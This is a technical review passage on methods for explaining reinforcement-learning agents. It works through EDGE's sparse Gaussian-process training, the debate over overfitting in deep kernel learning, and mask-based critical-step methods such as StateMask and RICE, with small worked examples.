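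The inequality holds by Jensen's inequality, because the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. For the numbers 1 and 0.01, the log of the average is −0.68 and the average of the logs is −2.30. The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Its first term is larger when the functions fit the returns better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log *q*(*u*)/*p*(*u*) under *q*, which is zero when *q*(*u*) equals the prior *p*(*u*) and grows as *q*(*u*) moves away from it.

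The factor *p*(*f*|*u*) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves a KL term that involves 600 values instead of 6.38 million, which makes the method computationally feasible.

The supplement to EDGE also derives the size of the gap:

$$\log p(y) - \mathrm{ELBO} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(f,u)\,\|\,p(f,u\mid y)\big].$$

With the kernel and the networks held fixed, log *p*(*y*) is constant, so raising the ELBO must bring *q* closer to the true posterior. But training also changes the kernel and the networks, and the ELBO can rise because the gap between it and log *p*(*y*) has shrunk, while log *p*(*y*) stays the same or even falls. Guo and colleagues' claim that maximising the ELBO automatically maximises the marginal likelihood, *p*(*y*), is therefore too strong.

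Leftover variance is one source of the gap. For ordinary regression with noise variance σ², *Deep Sigma Point Processes* (2020) shows that it lowers the bound by the sum of the leftover variances divided by 2σ². In the small example with σ² = 0.1, a single data point lowers the bound by 0.632 ÷ 0.2 = 3.16. Training can reduce this penalty by moving the inducing point, but it can also do so by raising σ², which makes the model treat real patterns as noise, or by lengthening the length-scale, which smooths them away. An unexpectedly large σ² can therefore be a sign of too few inducing points.

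### Whitening and minibatches

Nearby inducing points have similar function values, which makes *q*(*u*) hard to optimise. If two values have a correlation of 0.99, a step that changes one without the other is almost always wrong, so the optimiser has to change both together in small steps.

Whitening changes the coordinates. With *K*_uu = *LL*ᵀ, the model writes *u* = *Lv* and learns a distribution for *v* instead, *q*(*v*) = N(μᵥ, *S*). For two inducing points one length-scale apart,

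$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.607 & 0.795 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_1 = v_1, \qquad u_2 = 0.607\,v_1 + 0.795\,v_2 .$$

Under the prior, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are independent with variance 1, so the optimiser can change either one freely. The KL term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big] = \tfrac12\big(\operatorname{tr} S + \mu_v^{\top}\mu_v - M - \log|S|\big),$$

where *M* is the number of inducing points, and the kernel drops out of it altogether. Cortinovis, Aitchison and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse-Free Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, report that whitening often improves optimisation and that popular software packages use it by default.

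Averaging *p*(*f*|*u*) over *q*(*u*) gives the distribution of the function values at the recorded steps:

$$q(f) = \mathcal{N}\!\big(K_{fu}L^{-\top}\mu_v,\;\; K_{ff} + K_{fu}L^{-\top}(S-I)L^{-1}K_{uf}\big).$$

In the one-point example, the mean is 0.607μᵥ and the variance is 0.632 + 0.368*S*. With *S* = 1 the variance is 1, as in the prior. With *S* = 0 it is still 0.632, and even a thousand observations at that data point would not lower it below that unless the inducing point moved. The supplement has *K*_uu^(−1/2) where this formula has the inverse of *L* or of its transpose. Someone who implements the method with a Cholesky factor has to use the correct one of these two in each place.

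The fit term of the ELBO is a sum over episodes, because each return depends only on its own episode's function values. The sum over a random batch, multiplied by the number of episodes in the data and divided by the number in the batch, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full sum. Guo and colleagues use batches of 40, so an epoch (one pass through the You-Shall-Not-Pass data) takes 798 updates, and the multiplier is also about 798. Omitting the multiplier would give the KL term about 798 times its proper weight, which would typically lead to a KL close to zero and nearly the same prediction for every episode.

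A batch of 40 episodes contains *B* = 8,000 steps. Cortinovis and colleagues estimate that an update takes on the order of *BM*² + *M*³ operations. With *M* = 600, that is 2.9 billion plus 0.2 billion, and the smaller term is for the inversion, the step that made the exact model impossible.

### The fit term for continuous returns

For games with continuous returns, EDGE predicts *y*ᵢ as a weighted sum of the episode's function values plus normal noise of variance σ². Let νᵢ be the row of *T* means that *q*(*f*) gives for episode *i*, and Σᵢ their *T* × *T* covariance matrix. The prediction then has mean νᵢ*w*ᵀ and variance *w*Σᵢ*w*ᵀ. The average of a squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so

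$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - F^{(i)}w^{\top})^2\big] = (y_i - \nu_i w^{\top})^2 + w\,\Sigma_i\,w^{\top},$$

and summing the log of the normal density over *N* episodes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(f)}[\log p(y\mid f)] = -\frac{N}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(y_i-\nu_i w^{\top})^2 + w\,\Sigma_i\,w^{\top}\Big].$$

No sampling is necessary. The largest covariance block has 200 rows, since the formula never asks how steps in two different episodes vary together.

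The version in the supplement puts the factor *N*/2 in front of the whole expression, which multiplies the squared errors by an extra factor of *N*. With this version, the best σ² is the sum of the bracketed terms instead of their average. Substituting the best σ² back into either version gives the same function of the other parameters, apart from a constant, so the weights would be the same, but the stated uncertainty about returns would be far too large.

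The term *w*Σᵢ*w*ᵀ affects the explanation as well as the fit, because it penalises weight on steps whose function values are uncertain. Suppose a version of EDGE without the episode component has learned the button game, and the mean function values at step 3 (the press) and step 4 (the lamp) each predict the return perfectly. Suppose also that the leftover variances are independent, with values of 0.632 at step 3 and 0.1 at step 4. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, training minimises 0.632*w*² + 0.1(1 − *w*)², which gives *w* = 0.14. The lamp gets 86% of the weight only because an inducing point lies closer to it.

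In a game this small, 600 inducing points would cover every situation and the problem would disappear, but it might remain in a game with millions of varied steps. Refitting the model with more inducing points and comparing the step rankings would show whether the approximation has affected the scores.

### The fit term for wins and losses

When episodes end in a win or a loss, the model applies a softmax to the weighted sum to get a probability, so the average of log *p*(*y*|*f*) has no closed form. Guo and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo, drawing function values from *q*(*f*) and averaging the log probability of the recorded result over the draws.

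The draws must also show the optimiser how to improve *q*(*f*), so they use the *reparameterization trick*. Instead of drawing *f* directly, they draw standard normal numbers ε and compute

$$f = \mu_f + L_f\,\varepsilon, \qquad L_f L_f^{\top} = \Sigma_f .$$

The randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on any parameter. For a given ε, *f* is an ordinary function of the mean and covariance, and the optimiser can differentiate through it.

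As an example, let *a* be a single number with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and let σ(*a*) be the probability of a win. Suppose the agent won and the three draws of ε are −1, 0 and 1. The values of *a* are then 1, 2 and 3, and the log probabilities are −0.313, −0.127 and −0.049, which average −0.163. The derivative of this average is 0.145 with respect to the mean and −0.074 with respect to the standard deviation. The optimiser therefore raises the mean and lowers the standard deviation, which makes the prediction of a win stronger and less uncertain. The KL term limits how far these changes go.

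A game with two results doesn't need 200 sampled function values per episode. The probability of a win depends on a single weighted sum of these values, which is normal because the values are jointly normal. Its mean and variance follow from νᵢ, Σᵢ and the difference between the two lists of weights. Averaging over one normal variable takes only an easy numerical integral, and *Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2025) mentions such quadrature as the alternative to Monte Carlo. Quadrature would remove the sampling noise from training on all three win-or-loss games in EDGE.

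Guo and colleagues also draw function values to predict the result of a new episode, but here they average the probabilities instead of their logs. In regression, the predicted return has mean ν*w*ᵀ and variance *w*Σ*w*ᵀ + σ².

### The subset-of-regressors shortcut

EDGE's software also offers an approximation that takes less computation, called subset of regressors. It drops the leftover covariance and treats *f* as fully determined by *u*, so a draw requires only *M* random numbers, regardless of the number of steps.

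In the one-point example, this changes the variance from 0.632 + 0.368*S* to 0.368*S*. Far from every inducing point, the covariances approach zero, so the variance is near 0 with the shortcut and near 1 with the full formula. The shortcut therefore gives the lowest variance where the model has the least information. *PolicyGuard* treats high variance as a warning that something has changed the agent's behaviour, which depends on variance being high in unfamiliar situations, so the shortcut is unsuitable for similar uses. It does remove the penalty that moved weight from the press to the lamp, but only by ignoring the uncertainty.

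### What training costs

Guo and colleagues compare how long each method takes to train for one epoch on a server with four NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processors. One method, an attention network, has a recurrent network similar to the one in the Gaussian-process model but no Gaussian process, so the difference between their times shows roughly how much training time the Gaussian process adds.

| Game | Inducing points | Attention (min:s) | EDGE (min:s) | Extra time |
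|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 | 6:49 | 7:20 | 8% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 600 | 2:43 | 3:40 | 35% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 600 | 1:55 | 3:08 | 63% |
| CartPole | 100 | 0:32 | 1:44 | 225% |
| Pendulum | 600 | 0:35 | 1:20 | 129% |

They call the overhead slight, which is fair for Pong, where processing the images probably takes most of the time. The percentage overhead is larger in the other games, but the extra time is at most 73 seconds per epoch. Over 200 epochs, Kick-And-Defend takes about 10.4 hours with EDGE and 6.4 with attention.

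On Kick-And-Defend they also varied the number of inducing points from 200 to 1,000. More points generally improved the predictions and the quality of the explanations but slowed training. Going from 200 to 600 points added only 13.9% to the training time, although the operation count above rises at least ninefold, so the matrix algebra is evidently a small part of the training time at this size. CartPole also suggests this, since it has a sixth of Pendulum's inducing points but a larger overhead in seconds, perhaps because it has twice as many steps to process.

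It is therefore practical to try more inducing points. The number needed depends on the data. In Cortinovis and colleagues' regression tests, performance on one data set levelled off at 1,000 to 2,000 points, while on another it was still improving at 4,000. The sensible procedure is to increase the number until neither the held-out predictions nor the ranking of the steps changes.

The inducing points' starting positions matter too. Cortinovis and colleagues place the points with k-means++, a clustering method that spreads them over the data, and recommend holding them still for the first few iterations and then moving them slowly. With only 1,000 points on the harder data set, however, slow movement made the result worse. In EDGE, the embeddings move during training, so positions that cover the data at the start may not do so later. It seems safer to train the recurrent network for a while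 before placing the inducing points. If two of them end up almost on top of each other, *K*_uu becomes nearly impossible to invert and the Cholesky decomposition may fail. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of *K*_uu.

### Overfitting inside the kernel

EDGE is an example of *deep kernel learning*, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them. People had hoped that the marginal likelihood would protect such models from overfitting. For ordinary regression, with *K* the covariance matrix of the data including noise,

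$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^{\top}K^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K| \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The first term measures the fit and the second penalises complexity, since a model flexible enough to fit anything has a large determinant.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that this protection can fail. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 data points, a deep kernel gave a jagged curve that was badly wrong outside the data. A plain neural network of the same depth overfitted less. The deep kernel had made almost all points highly correlated, which lowers the determinant. Ober and colleagues explain this by proving that the fit term always equals −*N*/2 once training has found the best overall scale for the kernel. They conclude that the complexity term then drives training towards correlating all the points.

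Wilson and Hu were among the researchers who named the method. In their *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), written with Salakhutdinov and Xing, they object that the best scale itself depends on the data and on the other parameters. Substituting it back gives

$$-\tfrac{N}{2}\log\!\big(\tfrac1N\, y^{\top}\hat K^{-1}y\big) \;-\; \tfrac12\log|\hat K| ,$$

where *K̂* is the matrix without the scale, so a measure of fit is still there. If the original argument were right, they add, ordinary kernels would always learn huge length-scales and draw nearly straight lines, which they don't.

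The algebra supports the reply, but deep kernels can still overfit. An ordinary kernel can only stretch all inputs alike, so high correlation reduces its accuracy, whereas a network can rearrange them. If the network memorises the training data and places each input on a line at the position of its label, a very smooth function fits perfectly and both terms look excellent. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) likewise warns that a deep kernel can overfit while its complexity appears low. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit and don't dispute the experiments.

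Training on small random batches helped in those experiments. Ober and colleagues trained a model to predict people's ages from photographs, starting from a pretrained network. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 200 raised the ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 but lowered the average log probability of the test labels from −4.7 to −10.4. The typical error improved slightly, so the larger batch mainly made the model's confidence estimates worse. A higher ELBO is therefore no reason to prefer one deep kernel over another, and kernels should be compared on held-out episodes.

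EDGE trains on batches of 40 episodes and has tens of thousands of labels. Its test accuracy of at least 99.2% on the three win-or-loss games shows no sign of this problem. An analyst with a few hundred episodes would have more reason to worry. Both sides of the dispute discuss training the network first and then freezing it while the Gaussian process learns. In Ober and colleagues' larger-batch tests, the frozen version gave better test probabilities than the one that kept training.

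High accuracy doesn't rule out a milder form of the same effect. The objective favours embeddings that put episodes with equal returns close together, which may help explain EDGE's clusters of wins and losses.

### Tighter bounds and faster algebra

Two papers deal with the leftover variance. *New Bounds for Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, 2025) replaces the fixed *p*(*f*|*u*) in the approximation with a more flexible distribution. *Tighter sparse variational Gaussian processes* (Bui, Ashman and Turner, 2025) lets the conditional variances at the training points shrink below their prior values.

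The one-point example shows what this gains. Keep the conditional mean but let the data reduce the leftover variance from *r* = 0.632 to some smaller *s*. The bound then loses *s*/2σ² for the remaining uncertainty, plus a KL cost of ½(*s*/*r* − 1 − log(*s*/*r*)) for departing from the prior. The total is smallest at

$$s = \frac{1}{1/r + 1/\sigma^2} \approx 0.086 ,$$

where it equals ½ log(1 + *r*/σ²) ≈ 1.0, compared with 3.16 before. A model that pays less for leftover variance has less reason to inflate σ² or smooth the function too much, and Titsias reports less underfitting in his experiments. Bui and colleagues found that their version matched or beat the standard method throughout, at the same computational cost.

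This looks like the recent advance most useful to EDGE, because the leftover variance can distort EDGE's weights. The formulas would need some work, because EDGE has one label per 200 function values instead of one for each, as in standard regression.

Other work reduces the time per update. Guo and colleagues suggested interpolating the kernel on a grid or replacing the Cholesky decomposition with another numerical method. Cortinovis and colleagues avoid the decomposition by learning an extra matrix that approaches the required inverse through multiplications, which suit graphics processors better. Their method was up to 1.4 times as fast as the standard whitened method with 1,000 to 4,000 inducing points. EDGE would gain little, because it uses 600 points and its recurrent network probably takes most of the time.

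*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) makes a larger change by giving each coordinate of the embedding its own one-dimensional Gaussian process and adding up the results. The inducing points lie on a fixed, evenly spaced grid, and the kernel is the Laplace kernel, exp(−θ|*x* − *x*′|), which gives rougher functions than the squared-exponential one. With this kernel, the process can be written as a sum of local bumps, most of which are zero at any given input. With 129 bumps, only 9 are nonzero, and with 1,025, only 12 are.

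On the image data set CIFAR-10, this cut the time per epoch from 46.9 seconds for a standard deep-kernel method to 17.3, with about the same accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100, the restrictions lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.4% for a model with the squared-exponential kernel to 76.6% for SIKA-GP. More inducing points hardly helped. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.6% with 5 per coordinate and 94.8% with 1,025. The design would suit EDGE's sum of a step component and an episode component, but the recurrent network would have to capture any pattern that depends on two coordinates jointly.

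### Uncertainty about the weights

These methods describe uncertainty about *f*, and therefore about the return, but the weights *w* are a *point estimate* with no error bars. In the button game, a model with all its weight on the lamp would predict every return correctly and with certainty.

To get a distribution over the weights, Guo and colleagues suggest sampling from the posterior. For continuous returns there is a cheaper option, which follows from the formula for the fit term. That formula is quadratic in *w*. If the lasso penalty gives way to a normal prior with variance τ² for each weight, and the approximation treats *w* and *f* as independent, the best distribution for *w* is normal with covariance

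$$V = \Big(\frac{1}{\tau^2}I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\nu_i^{\top}\nu_i + \Sigma_i\big)\Big)^{-1}.$$

Suppose that in the button game the function values at steps 3 and 4 are always equal and are known exactly, so that Σᵢ = 0. The data then determine the sum of the two weights very precisely but leave their difference as uncertain as it was under the prior. With τ = 1, the standard deviation of the difference stays at 1.41 however many episodes there are, so the analyst can see that the recordings can't separate the press from the lamp.

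Leftover variance spoils this. With a variance of only 0.01 at each of the two steps, σ² = 0.1 and 31,900 episodes, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.025, even though the recordings contain no more information than before. The approximation adds a penalty on both weights for the leftover variance in every episode, and the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. This makes it look nearly certain that press and lamp matter equally. Such error bars would be trustworthy only if adding inducing points barely changed them.

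Refitting the model on random resamples of the episodes doesn't need this formula and also works for wins and losses. It shows how much the scores depend on which episodes the analyst happened to record. Twenty full fits of Kick-And-Defend would take about 209 hours at the speeds above, though freezing the recurrent network and refitting only the Gaussian process and the weights should take much less time. Like refitting from different starting points, resampling can still miss the ambiguity between press and lamp, because the two match perfectly in every resample.

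## Finding critical steps by masking

A mask network learns which steps it can hide or randomise without changing the return. The remaining steps are the critical ones. The Deep State Identifier blanks out frames of a recorded video and tests whether a return predictor still predicts the result correctly. StateMask replaces the agent's actions in a simulator and tests whether the agent still gets as high a return. This is enough to separate the press from the lamp in the button game, which refitting a return predictor can't do.

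### Hiding frames from a return predictor

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues present the Deep State Identifier in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*. The method needs only each episode's video and return. A return predictor *G* learns from complete videos. A second network, the detector *D*, gives each frame of a video *s* a mask value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the frames by these values produces the masked video *s* ⊙ *D*(*s*).

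Write ℓ for the predictor's error on an episode with return *y*, measured by cross-entropy for wins and losses and by squared error for continuous returns. The detector minimises

$$L_D = \lambda_s\,\ell\big(G(s\odot D(s)),\,y\big) + \lambda_r\,\lVert D(s)\rVert_1 - \lambda_v\,\ell\big(G(s\odot(1-D(s))),\,y\big).$$

The *importance preservation loss*, weighted by λₛ, is small if the predictor can recover the return from the frames that the detector keeps. The detector could achieve this by keeping every frame, so the *compactness loss* (λᵣ) penalises the sum of the mask values. The *reverse loss* (λᵥ) inverts the mask so that the predictor receives only the dropped frames, and rewards the detector if the prediction is wrong.

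Suppose a video of the button game shows both the press at step 3 and the lamp at step 4. Either frame is enough to predict the return, so without the reverse loss the detector could keep one and drop the other. The reverse loss penalizes this, because the return can still be predicted from the dropped frames. A large enough λᵥ therefore makes the detector keep both. An analyst then learns that both frames reveal the result, but not that the press caused it.

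Masked videos also have no true return, because no agent produced them, so Liu and colleagues rely on the predictor to generalise from complete videos. In the button game, if 1 stands for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one, blanking the lamp in a won game sets it to 0, as in a lost game. A predictor that relies on the lamp will then confidently predict a loss. The reverse loss encourages such errors. If the agent won, the cross-entropy is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 4.6 for a prediction of 0.01, so the detector gains more from dropped frames that mislead the predictor than from frames that contain no information.

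The experiments used five data sets from three environments:

| Data set | Training episodes | Test episodes | Average frames per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, successes and failures | 2,000 | 400 | 32 and 26 |
| Grid world, two policies | 1,995 | 400 | 32 and 39 |
| Pong, one policy | 21,500 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Pong, several policies | 21,500 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Seaquest | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,652 |

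In the grid world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a yellow door and reach a ball while seeing only its immediate surroundings. Liu and colleagues labelled the frames they considered critical, such as those just before the agent opens a door or picks up the key, and compared the detector's choices with these labels. They report the F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the labelled frames and flags few others.

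| Losses used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Importance preservation | 68.98% |
| Importance preservation and compactness | unstable |
| Compactness and reverse | 74.42% |
| Importance preservation and reverse | 76.09% |
| All three | 80.28% |

The detector in the first row, trained with importance preservation alone, marked every frame as critical. If it literally did so, its F1 score of 69% means that about 53% of the test frames carried the label "critical". The improvement to 80% is real, but because about half the frames are correct answers, it is only weak evidence that a detector can find the few frames that decide an episode.

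The confidence scores are more convincing. The detector gave frames around the opening of an ordinary door a score of 81 out of 100 when the agent had the key and 67 when it didn't, so its scores evidently depend on the agent's history. The score was 88 for the locked door and about 54 for ordinary frames. In another experiment, the predictor learned to tell two policies apart instead of predicting the return. One policy always took the agent into a useless room after it had found the key, and the detector gave its highest scores to the frames in that room.

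In Pong, Liu and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions at the 30 highest-scoring frames. The win rate fell by 77.7 percentage points, compared with 65.5 for EDGE. Disturbing 30 random frames lowered it by about 55 points (the paper's table omits the minus sign), but the same paper lists drops of only 20 points for RUDDER and 30 for saliency methods. Liu and colleagues took the results for the older methods from the EDGE paper. The much smaller drops for RUDDER and saliency methods than for random frames suggest that the experiments differed in some way, so the lead over EDGE is also uncertain.

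The detector also depends heavily on the policy it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues applied a detector trained on one Pong policy to policies trained from other random seeds, the win rate fell by 30.7 points, compared with 63.3 points for random frames. Training the detector on several policies raised the drop to 85.5 points. A developer who retrains the agent will probably need to retrain the detector too.

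In Seaquest, the detector set how many steps ahead a learning agent looked when it updated its *Q*-values. The agent scored 4,147 on average, compared with 1,987 with a fixed look-ahead of five steps and 3,937 with the best fixed look-ahead found by search. The detector's advantage over the search is small, since both scores varied by about 400 between runs.

### Randomising the agent's actions

StateMask requires a simulator and query access to the agent's policy, but not access to the policy's network or value function. At each step, the mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent takes its own action, and if it outputs 1, that action is replaced by one drawn uniformly at random from the other available actions. A step's importance is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 at that step.

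Cheng and colleagues treat the target agent as part of the environment. The mask network then becomes a reinforcement-learning agent of its own, with "keep" and "replace" as its two actions. Write π̄ for the target agent's policy, π for the combination of agent and mask, and η for the expected return. The mask's parameters θ should minimise the difference in return:

$$J(\theta) = \min_\theta\,\lvert \eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)\rvert .$$

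For the button game, this gives:

| Presses that the mask replaces | Expected return | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0 |
| steps 1, 2 and 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| step 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| all four | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The replacement must differ from the agent's own choice, so with two buttons it is always the other button. The agent's choice is correct nine times in ten, so the replacement is correct one time in ten. (Choosing between both buttons at random would be correct half the time.) If the mask replaces the press at step 3 with probability *m*, the expected return is 0.9 − 0.8*m*, which equals the unmasked agent's return only when *m* = 0. Replacing the press at step 4 doesn't change the return, however well the lamp predicts the result.

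A mask that never replaces anything also closes the gap, so Cheng and colleagues require it to replace at least a fraction *c* of the actions. The training objective expresses this requirement as a bonus for masking, weighted by *w*. In the button game, the bonus leads the mask to replace the presses at steps 1, 2 and 4, which leaves step 3 as the only critical step.

Because the mask can replace many actions in one game, it can detect critical stretches of play that the *Q* gap misses, such as a rally in Pong. But the choice of which actions to keep in such a stretch can be arbitrary. Suppose the agent always presses green and wins if it presses green at step 2 *or* step 3. The mask can replace either press but not both, so it will rate one as critical and the other as unimportant. Retraining it with another random seed might reverse the two ratings.

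### Why the training can oscillate

The absolute value in the objective makes the mask difficult to train. Cheng and colleagues point out that training may never converge if the mask is simply updated to lower the return whenever the masked agent's return is above the target agent's, and to raise it otherwise. For example, if the target agent's return is 0.90 and the masked agent's is 0.88, an upward update might overshoot to 0.93 and the next, downward update might overshoot to 0.87, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.03.

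They prevent this by limiting how far each update may go. The gap can't grow if the new return lies between the old one and its mirror image on the other side of the target:

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\,\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} .$$

In the example, any new return from 0.88 to 0.92 is acceptable. The new return isn't known before the new mask has played, but a result from trust region policy optimization, an earlier training algorithm, supplies an estimate. Let *L*(θ) be the new mask's return as estimated from games played with the old mask. The estimate is off by at most *C* · KL, where *C* is a constant and KL is the largest divergence, in any state, between the choices of the old and new masks. Two conditions are therefore sufficient:

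$$L(\theta) \ge \eta_{\text{old}} + C\cdot\mathrm{KL}, \qquad L(\theta) + C\cdot\mathrm{KL} \le 2\,\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} .$$

These conditions work only while the masked agent earns less than the target. If the masked agent earns 0.93 and the target earns 0.90, the new return would have to be at least 0.93 and at most 0.87, which is impossible. This matters little for strong agents, because random actions seldom improve them. The proof gives no guarantee for weak agents that random actions improve, which happens often.

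The practical algorithm doesn't depend on the conditions being satisfiable, because it puts the upper limit into the objective with a multiplier λ that starts at zero. It works as follows:

1. Let the target agent play 500 games and average the discounted returns to estimate η(π̄).
2. Play with the current mask, recording each state, the mask's choice and the reward.
3. Estimate the advantage *A*ₜ of each choice to keep or replace an action.
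4. Update the mask.
5. Raise λ if the estimated return is above the upper limit, and lower it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

The fourth step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much a policy can change at once. With ρₜ for the new probability of the mask's choice divided by the old one, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{sgn}(1-\lambda)\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big) + w\,\Pr(\text{replace}\mid s_t)\Big].$$

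Cheng and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so changes in probability of more than 20% bring no further gain. The update raises the return while λ is below 1 and lowers it once λ passes 1. The algorithm still switches direction, but λ changes gradually, so a single small overshoot does not necessarily trigger a switch.

The flipped formula is flawed because the minus sign stands outside the minimum and turns it into a maximum, so the clipping no longer limits the changes it should. It would be better to flip the sign of *A*ₜ and leave the minimum as it is. The algorithm also replaces the largest KL divergence with an average and then with clipping, so the proof covers an idealised version of it. The practical evidence is better. Cheng and colleagues plot the gap for all ten of their games and report that it fell steadily until training converged.

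In five of those games they set *w* to 0, which removes the reward for masking, but critical steps can still stand out. In the button game, a mask that starts by replacing half of all presses would learn not to mask step 3, while the reward would not favor masking the other steps more or less often. Those steps' scores would stay near 0.5 because training started there, so they would not measure importance. When Cheng and colleagues varied *w* between 0 and 0.01 in two games, the quality of the explanations hardly changed, but larger values raised the share of masked steps.

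Training took between 800 steps for CartPole and 80 million for StarCraft II.

### How well the mask preserves the return

Cheng and colleagues let each agent play 500 games with and without the mask, repeated this three times, and divided the difference in average return by the target agent's own return.

| Game | Target agent's discounted return | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% |
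| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% |

The mean error is 5.17%, so the masked agents do almost as well as the unmasked ones. This is encouraging, but the error figures mean little without the share of actions that each mask replaced, because a mask that replaces none has an error of zero. Cheng and colleagues plot this share for only Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

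Discounting also affects what the mask preserves. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps ahead counts for only 0.13 of its value. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a win earns 1 and a loss −1. The runner's win rate must be at least 62%, because random actions at high-scoring steps lowered it by 62 percentage points. Yet its discounted return is negative, presumably because its losses come earlier than its wins and are discounted less. A mask could then match this return while changing the win rate, for example by causing more losses but delaying them. For a game with a single final reward, training the mask without discounting or comparing win rates as well would be safer.

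The scores look plausible in the episodes that Cheng and colleagues show. In Pong, steps score high when the ball is flying towards the agent's paddle and low when it is flying away. In a won game of StarCraft II, the opening moves score high and the final assault scores low, because by then the enemy army is gone and the agent's units attack automatically. A return predictor could easily score the final assault above the opening moves, since the assault is the clearest sign of a win.

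In a lost game of Pong, EDGE's highest scores fell on the final miss. In the lost game that Cheng and colleagues show, StateMask's highest score falls on an earlier moment, when the paddle moves too far up as the ball approaches. In a lost game of Connect 4, the agent's second-to-last move scores highest. The agent could still have won before that move, but every choice after it lost. These are selected examples, though StateMask also had higher fidelity than EDGE and two value-based scores in all ten games.

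### Helpful and harmful steps can cancel

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss steps whose effects on the return offset each other. This can happen even in a tiny game. Suppose pressing green earns 0.5 at step 2 and 0.5 at step 3. The agent presses green with probability 0.9 at step 2 and 0.1 at step 3, so its expected return is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

| Presses that the mask replaces | Expected return | Difference |
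|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 |
| step 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| step 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| steps 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Replacing both presses leaves the expected return unchanged, because the loss at step 2 equals the gain at step 3. The bonus for masking therefore favors masking both steps. StateMask would then rate both as unimportant, although replacing either press alone changes the expected return by 0.4.

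An analyst can detect this by replacing the actions one step at a time and recording whether the return rises or falls. Testing every step this way takes many more simulations than running a trained mask, but the analyst could test only the stretches of play that the mask rates as unimportant and that a human finds suspicious.

### RICE: maximising the return instead

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, a method for improving agents that have stopped making progress, simplify the mask's training. They assume that in every state, a random action has an average advantage of zero or less:

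$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{random}}\big[A^{\bar\pi}(s,a)\big] \le 0 \quad\text{for all } s .$$

If so, the masked agent can't earn more than the original. This follows from a standard identity, which expresses the difference between two policies' returns as a sum of advantages:

$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\bar\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The sum runs over games that the masked agent plays. Wherever the mask keeps the agent's action, the average advantage is zero, because the advantage is measured against the policy's own average. Wherever it replaces the action, the average is zero or negative by assumption. The sum therefore can't be positive, and making the difference as small as possible is the same as making the masked agent's return as large as possible. (The RICE paper uses π for the target and π̄ for the masked agent, the reverse of the notation here.)

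To stop the mask from keeping every action, RICE adds a bonus α to the reward whenever the mask replaces one. Ordinary PPO can then train the mask without the multiplier or the estimate of the target agent's return. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, with fidelity comparable to StateMask's across eight tasks, including simulated robots, driving and network defence.

If steps don't interact, a bonus of α makes the mask replace an action when doing so lowers the expected return by less than α. In the button game, the mask keeps the action at step 3 for any α below 0.4, even if the replacement can be either button. Cheng and colleagues report that using 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 for α made little difference.

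They defend the assumption by arguing that a trained agent performs much better than a random one. That may be true on average, but the assumption has to hold in every state. Suppose that in one button game out of ten, a sign shows that red is correct, but the agent ignores it and presses green with probability 0.9 as usual. The agent wins 90% of the ordinary games and 10% of the games with the sign, or 82% overall, while a random agent would win 50%. But at step 3 of a game with the sign, the agent's expected return is 0.1, and a random press would raise it to 0.5. A random action therefore has an average advantage of +0.4, which violates the assumption.

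RICE's mask would replace the press in exactly those games, because doing so earns the mask both a higher return and the bonus. It would therefore rate step 3 as unimportant in those games, even though the agent makes its worst mistake there. Games with the sign account for half of the agent's losses, and someone debugging the agent would most want to find this step.

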